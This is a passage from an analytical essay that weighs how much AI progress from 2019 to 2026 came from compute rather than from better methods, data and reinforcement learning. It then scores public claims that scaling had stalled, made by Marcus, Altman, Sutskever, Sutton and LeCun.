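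Marcus agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), where he also claimed vindication. While playing, Astra had written itself notes in a compact algebra of objects, positions and rules, and Marcus had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of this kind. He was right that such models are useful. In 2020, though, he had presented them as a reason to invest in something other than large networks trained on text, and a descendant of those networks produced the notes.

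## Deciding how much of the progress came from scale

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, developers added compute, but they also changed the design of their networks, the text they train on and the kinds of training they use. A claim about "scale alone" is right only to the extent that compute caused the gains, so assessing it requires some way to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

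### Measuring methods in units of compute

Suppose an old training method needs 10^22 operations to reach a certain loss, and a newer one needs 10^21. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, because it helps as much as having ten times the compute. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by this gain, which is the amount it would have needed to get the same result with the old method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied the idea to image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

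For language models, the usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. Then they fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which every parameter and every training token becomes worth a little more each year:

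$$L=\frac{A}{(N e^{aT})^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D e^{bT})^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of years since a reference date. The rates a and b measure how fast methods improve. Compute is proportional to N times D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(a+b) every year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so methods became about 2.7 times as efficient each year. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

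If the central estimate held from 2014 to 2023, methods became 22,000 times as efficient, while compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed an efficiency gain anywhere near that large. They also divided the credit a second way, averaging the effect of each change over all the orders in which the changes could have come. By this method, larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement.

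Here is how the division works for a single year. If compute grows fourfold and better methods triple efficiency, effective compute grows twelvefold. Simple subtraction can't divide the credit, because more compute alone would add 3 units to the original 1, better methods alone would add 2, and together they add 11. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

$$\frac{\log 4}{\log 12} = 0.56$$

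Compute therefore accounts for about 56% of the growth and methods for 44%. Dividing the growth this way is a reasonable convention for loss, since under a power law each doubling of compute reduces the loss above the floor by the same proportion.

Compute's share of the progress depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which nobody knows well. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, lists estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess for all stages of training is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, its share is 38% at his best guess, 67% if methods improve twofold a year and 26% if they improve fiftyfold. His interval is therefore consistent with either compute or methods having driven most of the progress.

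The estimates are poor for several reasons. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks seldom stay useful long enough to show a trend. In a 2024 model, Ho also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could make the growth rate look up to nine times higher than it was, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating.

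Estimates that seem to agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the halving every 8 months with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and another study's threefold yearly gain. But the halving time concerns loss on old test texts, Amodei's figure is an impression, and the threefold gain is based on the cost of using open models. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later developers can match a level of ability that others have already reached. Catching up can take far fewer resources than advancing, partly because a developer can train a new model on the output of a stronger one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats methods as a simple multiplier on compute but acknowledges that this ignores the distinction.

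A forecast that gets compute right can still fail if it misjudges how quickly methods improve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute human-level AI might need and when the industry would have it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the report's premises impressively correct and its conclusion twenty years too late. The report's main weakness was its estimate of the rate at which methods would improve.

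### Methods that pay off only at scale

Ho finds one implication of his tenfold-a-year guess hard to believe. Methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, yet the two networks don't look very different. He suggests that better training data and inventions whose benefit grows with compute could explain the discrepancy.

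Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without various inventions and measured how much compute each one saved. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Combining everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to its successor, the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times they would have predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

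They then compared LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Its advantage grew because its loss falls along a steeper power law. If the old method's loss above the floor falls as C^−α and the new method's as C^−β, the compute-equivalent gain is

$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

where C is the compute that the old method uses and k is a constant. With exponents of 0.04 and 0.05, for example, the gain grows as C^0.2. Ten times the compute makes the new method's advantage 1.6 times as large, and a million times the compute makes it 16 times as large. If the exponents are equal, the advantage stays the same at every scale, which is what Gundlach's team found for nearly all the other inventions.

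Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to a typical large training budget of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from Hoffmann's correction to the balance of model size and data, and about 2.6-fold from everything else. The benefits of the first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as this total, a gap that better data or a slightly wrong exponent could explain.

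The 352 figure is shaky because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the result involves "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since earlier work on speech also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs.

If the effect is real, the credit can't be divided into separate shares for compute and methods. The compute of 2023 would have produced far less progress without the transformer, which would itself have looked like a useful but modest improvement without that much compute. The measured speed of progress also depends on the older model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large modern models whose methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared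 with an ordinary transformer.

The case for treating better data as a separate cause is stronger. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague named Han trained small models using different combinations of model designs from 2019 to 2025 and public collections of training text from the same years. Over the period, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. Based on the yearly rate they report, the combined gain was only about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. Larger collections of text are part of scale, but much of the improvement came from filtering, for example with a program that predicts which pages will help a model most.

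These experiments used at most 10^19 operations, and filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also doubt that efficiency is the right measure of work on model design. Very large training runs tend to break down because the corrections to the parameters grow out of control or memory runs out, and much of the design work went into preventing this. These changes save little compute in a small test, but the larger runs would have failed without them.

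### Reasoning models as a new kind of scaling

OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* includes two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one showing that accuracy rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other that it rises with the compute spent on thinking. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, after another tenfold increase in both training compute and thinking.

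OpenAI published the o1 graphs without numbers on the compute axis. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, 2024) reports that outsiders who reconstructed the graph of thinking time estimated that it ended at only about 2,000 tokens. The graph therefore did not indicate how well o1 would perform with 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

The first comparable public study of reinforcement learning came a year after o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on it. A test score can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

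$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of its possible gain with ten times C_mid and 99% with a hundred times. After that, more reinforcement learning of the same model on the same problems adds almost nothing to the score.

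The ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and using a larger model also raised it. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in long ones, so a company that chose its method from small experiments could pick the wrong one.

The first reasoning models gained mostly from a new method and longer answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as it had. Across several tests and companies, the estimate was around ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models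 probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. On a log scale, a 20% increase in compute is only 8% of a tenfold increase.

Thinking time contributed much of the rest. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to training and half to extended thinking, which made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long. OpenAI describes the step from o1 to o3 as the same approach with ten times the compute, which is more like ordinary scaling, though o3 may also have started from a newer base model.

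The timing only roughly matches the release of o1. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that growth in its capability index rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. That was five months before o1 came out, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

### The narrow and broad senses of "scale alone"

Before o1, the verdict on a prediction rarely depended on whether "scale" meant more pretraining or more compute of any kind, but now the distinction can reverse it. Suppose that in early 2024 a researcher predicted that scale alone would make language models much more capable by the end of 2025. The models did become much more capable, but whether the prediction was correct depends on which kind of scale the researcher meant.

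| Evidence | Narrow sense: more pretraining | Broad sense: more compute of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, scores 137 on the capability index against GPT-4o's 127 | Supports the claim | Supports the claim |
| o1 beats GPT-4o with under 20% more training compute | Counts against it | Mixed: a new method, but also much longer thinking |
| o3 improves on o1 with ten times the compute for reinforcement learning and thinking | Counts against it | Supports it strongly |
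| Better-chosen text makes training of small models up to 12 times as efficient | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Verdict | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |

One advantage of the narrow reading is that it matches what most people meant at the time. When OpenAI and its rivals spoke of scaling between 2020 and early 2024, they usually meant larger pretraining runs. Narayanan and colleagues explain that this promise was so exciting because developers "merely" had to increase data, model size and compute, without any breakthrough in methods. Reasoning models needed a new method, and in December 2024 its benefits were concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so,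 18 months of progress at the leading company came from sources other than larger pretraining. An assessor who counts all of that progress as "scale" is crediting forecasters with something they didn't predict.

Defenders of the broad reading can answer that nobody has tested the narrow one, because no company has increased pretraining a thousandfold "with nothing else changed". Developers also altered the data and the design between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and people still called it scaling. Throughout, researchers found methods that could use more compute, then supplied it, and performance rose along a fairly regular curve. Reinforcement learning fits that description, and Sutton's 2019 argument for search and learning also covers it.

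Pachocki's view is that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining created. One way to test this is to give the model many tries at each problem before it gets the later training. If it solves a problem at least once in a thousand tries, it already had the ability, and later training only made that ability more dependable.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on two open models, Qwen and Gemma, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The most common result was that the trained model did better on its first try but solved fewer problems than the original when both had 1,024 tries. That supports the idea that training mostly selects among strategies the model already has. But on BoxNet, a reasoning puzzle that the original Qwen rarely solved, success on the first try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 tries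 rose from 34% to 51%. About an eighth of the trained Qwen's solutions used a strategy that the original hadn't used in 16 tries at the same problem, though 16 tries are too few to prove that it never would. The gains in reasoning models therefore seem to come partly from pretraining and partly from reinforcement learning.

As with "cannot reason", the speaker's own words should decide which reading of "scale" to score, and a claim that fits both readings should get two scores. A 2021 remark about training bigger models on more text gets the narrow reading, and Sutton's essay gets the broad one. Even Sutskever told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that the term is a little ambiguous once it extends beyond pretraining.

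### Why loss is easier to predict than an ability

A claim about loss needs fewer such judgements and is much easier to get right. Because loss averages over a huge number of tokens, it falls smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly or stall. A benchmark might have only a hundred questions, and a model that gets half of them right will often score five points higher or lower on another, equally hard set just by chance.

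The shape of the curves matters too. Suppose a forecaster overestimates a future model's compute by a factor of three. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the predicted loss is only about 5% too low. On an S-shaped curve with B equal to 1, the same error can turn a true 25% of the possible gain into a predicted 50%. (A 5% error in loss is still serious, since it is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

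The method with the lower loss can have worse test scores. In Patel and Han's largest runs, a design based on the open model GPT-NeoX had a lower loss on unseen text than the GPT-2 design but scored worse on a set of ten fairly easy tests. A forecaster who correctly predicted the losses and relied on them to predict which design would score better on the tests would have been wrong. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that noise in the tests may explain the mismatch.

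Reasoning training has made individual abilities harder to predict from pretraining alone, because it helps some far more than others. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Models barely improved at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that tasks with checkable answers benefit most, but several models trained to reason beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended creative answers.

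The most accurate forecasts of ability so far are for problems similar to the training problems. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 hours of a training run to predict a model's score at 100,000 hours, and the actual score closely matched the prediction. They measured the score on a thousand mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. The model also kept improving on AIME problems from 2024, which were not in that collection.

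The pattern breaks down on less closely related tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many tasks outside mathematics, one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction in which its results moved on one programming benchmark when it had many tries. A forecaster could have learned very little about either result from the curve for mathematics.

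## Claims that scaling had stopped paying, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, well-known people said almost every year that scaling had reached its limit or soon would. Some of them ran companies that were spending billions of dollars on larger models. They disagreed about what would happen next, though news reports tended to treat their statements as the same claim. A few expected AI to stop improving. Others expected only that larger pretraining runs would bring smaller gains than before, or that language models would keep improving without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

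### Measuring whether progress has stalled

No single benchmark can settle whether AI has stalled, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops measuring anything. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score S on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

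$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The constant a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

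GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 127. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. If the best models had improved at that rate from GPT-4o's score, the record in November 2026 would have been about 142. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

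A straight line on this index doesn't prove that intelligence is growing at a constant rate, since the line could curve in other units. But a stall would look flat in any units, and the index has not been flat in any year since 2023. A more serious limitation is that the index can only include tasks that somebody knows how to score.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus made the best-known claim of this kind in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. The text is more cautious than the title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns.

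He argued that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which he did not consider the same as comprehension. He added that they were only observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding. He cited DeepMind's Gopher as evidence that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper on the chatbot LaMDA as evidence that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

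Both papers were less discouraging than Marcus suggested. Gopher's developers reported that logic and mathematics gained less from scale than other subjects, but that fact-checking and the detection of toxic language were among the areas that gained most. Google's team wrote that scale alone improved LaMDA's safety and factual accuracy, though less than it improved the quality of its conversation. They made larger gains by training the model on people's judgements and letting it look things up. These results support Marcus's view that size was not enough, but not his suggestion that it had stopped helping.

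The claim about reasoning was soon proved wrong. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a version of its 540-billion-parameter model with extra training on mathematical text. It solved 50% of the problems in a standard set of competition mathematics, up from a previous best of 7%. Minerva chose the most common answer from many attempts at each problem, so size was only part of the reason for the gain, but reasoning was clearly still improving.

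Marcus's predictions about truthfulness held up better. In April 2025 OpenAI tested its models on questions about public figures and found that o3 gave false answers to 33% of them, twice the rate of the older o1, even though o3 was much better at mathematics.

As in 2018, he proposed a hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules. One of his examples was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time, where a rule-based program beat the best neural network by about three to one. That was a fair argument for hybrids, but it was not evidence about the limits of scale, because the networks in the competition were tiny compared with GPT-3.

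Marcus also attacked Geoffrey Hinton in the essay, quoting him as saying in November 2020 that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Hinton went on to say, in the same sentence in MIT Technology Review, that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He also wanted a massive increase in scale. Hinton and Marcus therefore agreed that something more than scale was needed, but disagreed about whether it would come from within deep learning.

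In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay did argue that, and nobody has refuted it. But it also claimed that returns were already diminishing in 2022, and an assessor should score that claim as Marcus published it.

### Altman and the end of giant models

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that he thought this was "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". He said OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Meyer (2023), in a *Fortune* newsletter, took him to mean that ever-bigger language models were not the future.

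According to The Decoder, Altman was talking about parameter counts, and he compared the competition over them to the chip industry's race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Hardly anyone now knows the clock speed of the chip in their phone, although it is far more powerful than the chips of that period. Altman was arguing that parameter count had become a poor measure of a model. DeepMind's researchers had already shown this when Chinchilla beat a model four times its size.

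On that reading, Altman was mostly right. OpenAI built one more giant model, GPT-4.5, and in February 2025 it charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. It stopped selling the model to developers less than five months later. The broader reading, that OpenAI had stopped believing in scale, was wrong. Altman also mentioned physical limits on how many data centres the company could build and how fast, which suggests that he still wanted more compute. In November 2024, when newspapers were reporting that scaling had stalled, he posted on social media that "there is no wall".

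Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar remark that month. In a clip from Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he said that much of the progress had once come from scaling, most visibly between GPT-1 and GPT-3, but that "things will change a little bit". He said large training runs now took more time and infrastructure. He correctly expected progress to continue through improvements in many other areas.

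### The plateau of late 2024

The doubts received wide press coverage in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

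The word "plateaued" is that of the reporters, Hu and Tong. In the remarks they quoted directly, Sutskever said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, that everyone was now looking for the next thing, and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". He still favoured scaling something, and the reporters added that his company was working on another way to scale up pretraining.

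Sutskever explained himself more fully in December, when he accepted an award at NeurIPS for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. According to Dastin (2024), he told the audience that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that computing power would keep growing but the supply of human writing would not grow with it. The Decoder reports that he compared text to a fossil fuel and said the world had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet.

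Dario Amodei took the opposite view in an interview with Lex Fridman released the same week as the Reuters story. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement would think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027", where "there" meant AI as capable as the best human professionals in most fields. He did not fully endorse the extrapolation, and its deadline has not yet passed, but he was right that the rate of improvement would hold.

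Narayanan and colleagues disagreed with both sides in their December 2024 essay. They thought "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's class, because those models had already used most of the easily available text. But they called it premature to declare larger models dead, since nobody outside the companies knew whether the disappointing runs had hit a real limit or had failed because of temporary problems such as faulty hardware. Outsiders also didn't know whether any company had tried training on some obvious new sources of data, such as the full video content of YouTube.

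They also argued that the industry's sudden change of mind showed how unreliable its forecasts were. They wrote that Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and reason to play it down once he ran a company with much less money for computers. He did have those incentives, but the Stanford clip counts against this explanation of his views, because he was already expressing a milder version of the same view while he worked at OpenAI. A better reason for caution is that his account of the field's history has changed. In 2024 he called the 2010s the age of scaling, but a year later he said that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and that the age of scaling had begun in 2020.

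The essay's forecasts were mostly good. Its three authors correctly expected that letting models think for longer would bring rapid short-term gains, large in mathematics and programming but small in writing. They noticed that reasoning models worked badly as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and suggested that this would be fairly easy to fix. At the time, the best agent scored 38% on their own test of reproducing published research. A year later, Kapoor declared the test solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%. They were less accurate in expecting progress to become harder to predict, since the capability index has risen quite steadily.

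### Did larger pretraining runs bring less?

The losses OpenAI published for its models partly support the reports of a plateau. GPT-4's loss on the company's code was about 8% lower than GPT-3.5's. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, was larger and more expensive than GPT-4, but its loss was only about 4% lower. OpenAI has not published the compute for any of the three, so outsiders can't tell whether the power law had failed or the improvement was as small as the law predicts.

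Small reductions in loss could still be useful. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o on the capability index, more than a year's progress at the old rate. Its problem was that reasoning models such as o3 overtook it within two months.

Loss then fell much faster in 2026. If the measurements are sound, pretraining had not reached a permanent plateau in 2024. But the faster decline doesn't show that the old pretraining recipe was working again, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better data or methods.

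Sutskever's argument about data can be checked with arithmetic. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for training on good text more than once. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released that year, on about 15 trillion tokens, one-twentieth of that stock. Under Hoffmann's rule, training text should grow as the square root of compute, so 20 times as much text is enough for 400 (20²) times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit in about 3.7 years, around the start of 2028.

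The estimate of the stock could be three times too high or too low, and companies that train small models on extra text will run out sooner. Even so, "peak data" was a premature description of December 2024. Sutskever was right that the supply is finite, and he had set no date. In the same talk he also named ways around the limit, including synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from). A company that uses those methods could say either that pretraining "as we know it" has ended or that it continues with a new kind of text.

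The claim that old-style pretraining would bring smaller gains was therefore right about 2024 and 2025 in the sense that developers could get more improvement for their money from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. But people who concluded that AI progress as a whole would slow down were wrong.

### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. In the report's survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Many people cited the result as proof that experts had given up on scaling.

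*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the respondents were volunteers, and at most a few worked at the companies that train the largest models. The association also covers areas of AI that have little to do with neural networks. More than 60% of respondents thought that a system with anything like human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, a view that few people at OpenAI or Anthropic share.

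The question covered all current approaches, which was broader than many readers assumed. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models. Reasoning models were six months old by then, so a respondent might have counted reinforcement learning as either a current approach or a new one. The question fits the broad sense of scale better than the narrow one, which makes the 76% more striking.

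"Unlikely" is also a vague forecast. The 76% could include both someone who gave scaling a 30% chance of leading to AGI and someone who gave it 1%. If current methods succeed, their Brier scores will be 0.49 and 0.98. The question had no deadline, so nobody can score the answers unless AGI arrives. Until then, they are useful mainly as a record of opinion. Most of the researchers in the sample did not believe what the heads of the largest AI companies were saying, much as most language researchers had rejected the strong claim for scale in 2022.

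### Sutton and Sutskever in 2025

Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" had become a favourite text of people who believed in scaling language models, but in September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he regarded such models as a dead end. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation but not what would happen. It has no goal in the outside world, he said, so it has no way to judge from what happens there whether it said the right thing. People and animals predict what will happen and learn from their surprise throughout their lives.

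Sutton thought that more compute still brought gains, but that companies were using it for the wrong kind of learning. Language models learn from human text, which is a huge store of human knowledge, and his 2019 essay had warned against relying on built-in knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the essay's lesson.

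Reinforcement learning addresses part of this criticism. A model trained on whether the programs it writes pass their tests has a goal and gets external feedback. But it learns this way only during training, on tasks its developers chose, and its parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. Sutton did not say when the better systems would arrive, so his forecast remains unresolved.

Two months later Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling was ending and the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He agreed that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but did not believe it would transform everything. He said current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", though in the same answer he said they would continue to improve.

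Sutskever's main argument is that people learn better than today's models. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk from so little experience, since their ancestors did both for millions of years, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain why people learn them quickly. He concludes that people have a better learning method, which AI researchers have not yet found, and predicts that a machine able to learn like a person is 5 to 20 years away.

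Many people took the interview as an admission that scaling had failed. Three days after it came out, Sutskever posted a clarification, which The Decoder added to its story, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would continue to be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments. That seems unfair, because he had told Patel much the same thing, though the phrase "peter out" was bound to mislead people.

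The first half of Sutskever's clarification has held so far, since the index rose at least as fast in the year after it as in the year before. His remark about a hundredfold increase hasn't been tested yet, because at fivefold growth a year that increase would take almost three years, until about the autumn of 2028. His claim about a missing ingredient is hard to score because he declined to describe his ideas about it. His date for a machine that learns like a person is the most useful part, but it can't be proved wrong before 2045.

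*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical commentary, drew a more immediate warning from the conversation. Sutskever had said, citing posts on Twitter, that companies now spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. If so, they could no longer get gains from scaling reinforcement learning with only a small increase in the total training budget. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large, and multiplying it by a hundred makes the total about 50 times as large.

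The arithmetic is right, and is a good reason to expect that the jump from GPT-4o to o3 could not be repeated at the same price. But growth in the capability index did not slow in 2026. Companies had more compute, and better methods let them get more from it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a position between Amodei's and Sutskever's. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that about half of his laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into new ideas, and he expected to need both. In December 2025 he said that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* adds a reason for dividing the effort, which is that anyone who had said in early 2023 that nothing more was needed would have missed both reasoning models and the use of software tools. Pursuing both is a sensible research strategy, but a forecast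 that both will be needed is nearly impossible to get wrong.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun has held the most consistent position of anyone in this section. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds what he thinks should replace language models. In 2026 he was still saying that language models would never reach everyday common sense. He objects to training networks on text and to having them produce answers one token at a time, but not to making them large.

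LeCun supports the objection to text with his estimate that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as a language model's training text contains. He assumed 10 trillion tokens of text, but the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025, which reduces the ratio to about 14. Leading models now learn from images too, so developers are gradually removing any obstacle posed by the volume of data. LeCun's stronger point is about the kind of data. A child sees what happens after pushing a cup, but text mostly leaves such things out because everybody knows them.

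His objection to producing one token at a time rests on a formula. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

This shrinks exponentially, so LeCun concluded that long answers are doomed and that more training can't fix the problem. Reasoning models are strong evidence against him. At an error rate of one token in a thousand, the formula gives a 100,000-token chain of reasoning about one chance in 10^43 of success. In practice, longer chains make models more accurate. The formula assumes that a wrong step is final, but a reasoning model often detects a mistake and tries something else.

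LeCun's alternative is a design he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token itself. A JEPA looks at part of a video, x, and predicts a summary of the missing part, y:

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E(y)\rVert^2$$

E is a network that summarizes video as a list of numbers, and P is a second network that predicts one summary from the other. The summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and keep what matters, such as the path of a ball. A robot could then plan by predicting the summary that would follow from each of several actions and choosing the best action.

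The design fails if E outputs the same list of numbers for every video, because the error is then zero but the network has learned nothing. Researchers long relied on various tricks to prevent this. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun published a method called LeJEPA that replaces the tricks with one rule, which is that the lists for many inputs should spread out evenly in all directions, in the shape of a bell curve. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this shape gives the lowest error on later tasks that aren't known in advance. Using the features a large network learned this way, a simple classifier correctly labeled 79% of ImageNet photographs.

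In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could control an arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in roughly 65 to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from human-level intelligence, and nobody has shown that a JEPA can do the mathematics or programming that language models now do. LeCun may be right that language models lack something essential, but he has not yet shown that his own design provides it.

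The table gives the verdicts as of December 2026. Claims that AI would stall have failed, and claims about human-level intelligence are all still open.

| Claim | Date | What it is about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may be near diminishing returns (Marcus) | March 2022 | Overall progress | Wrong, though he hedged |
| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy (Marcus) | March 2022 | Ability | Partly right |
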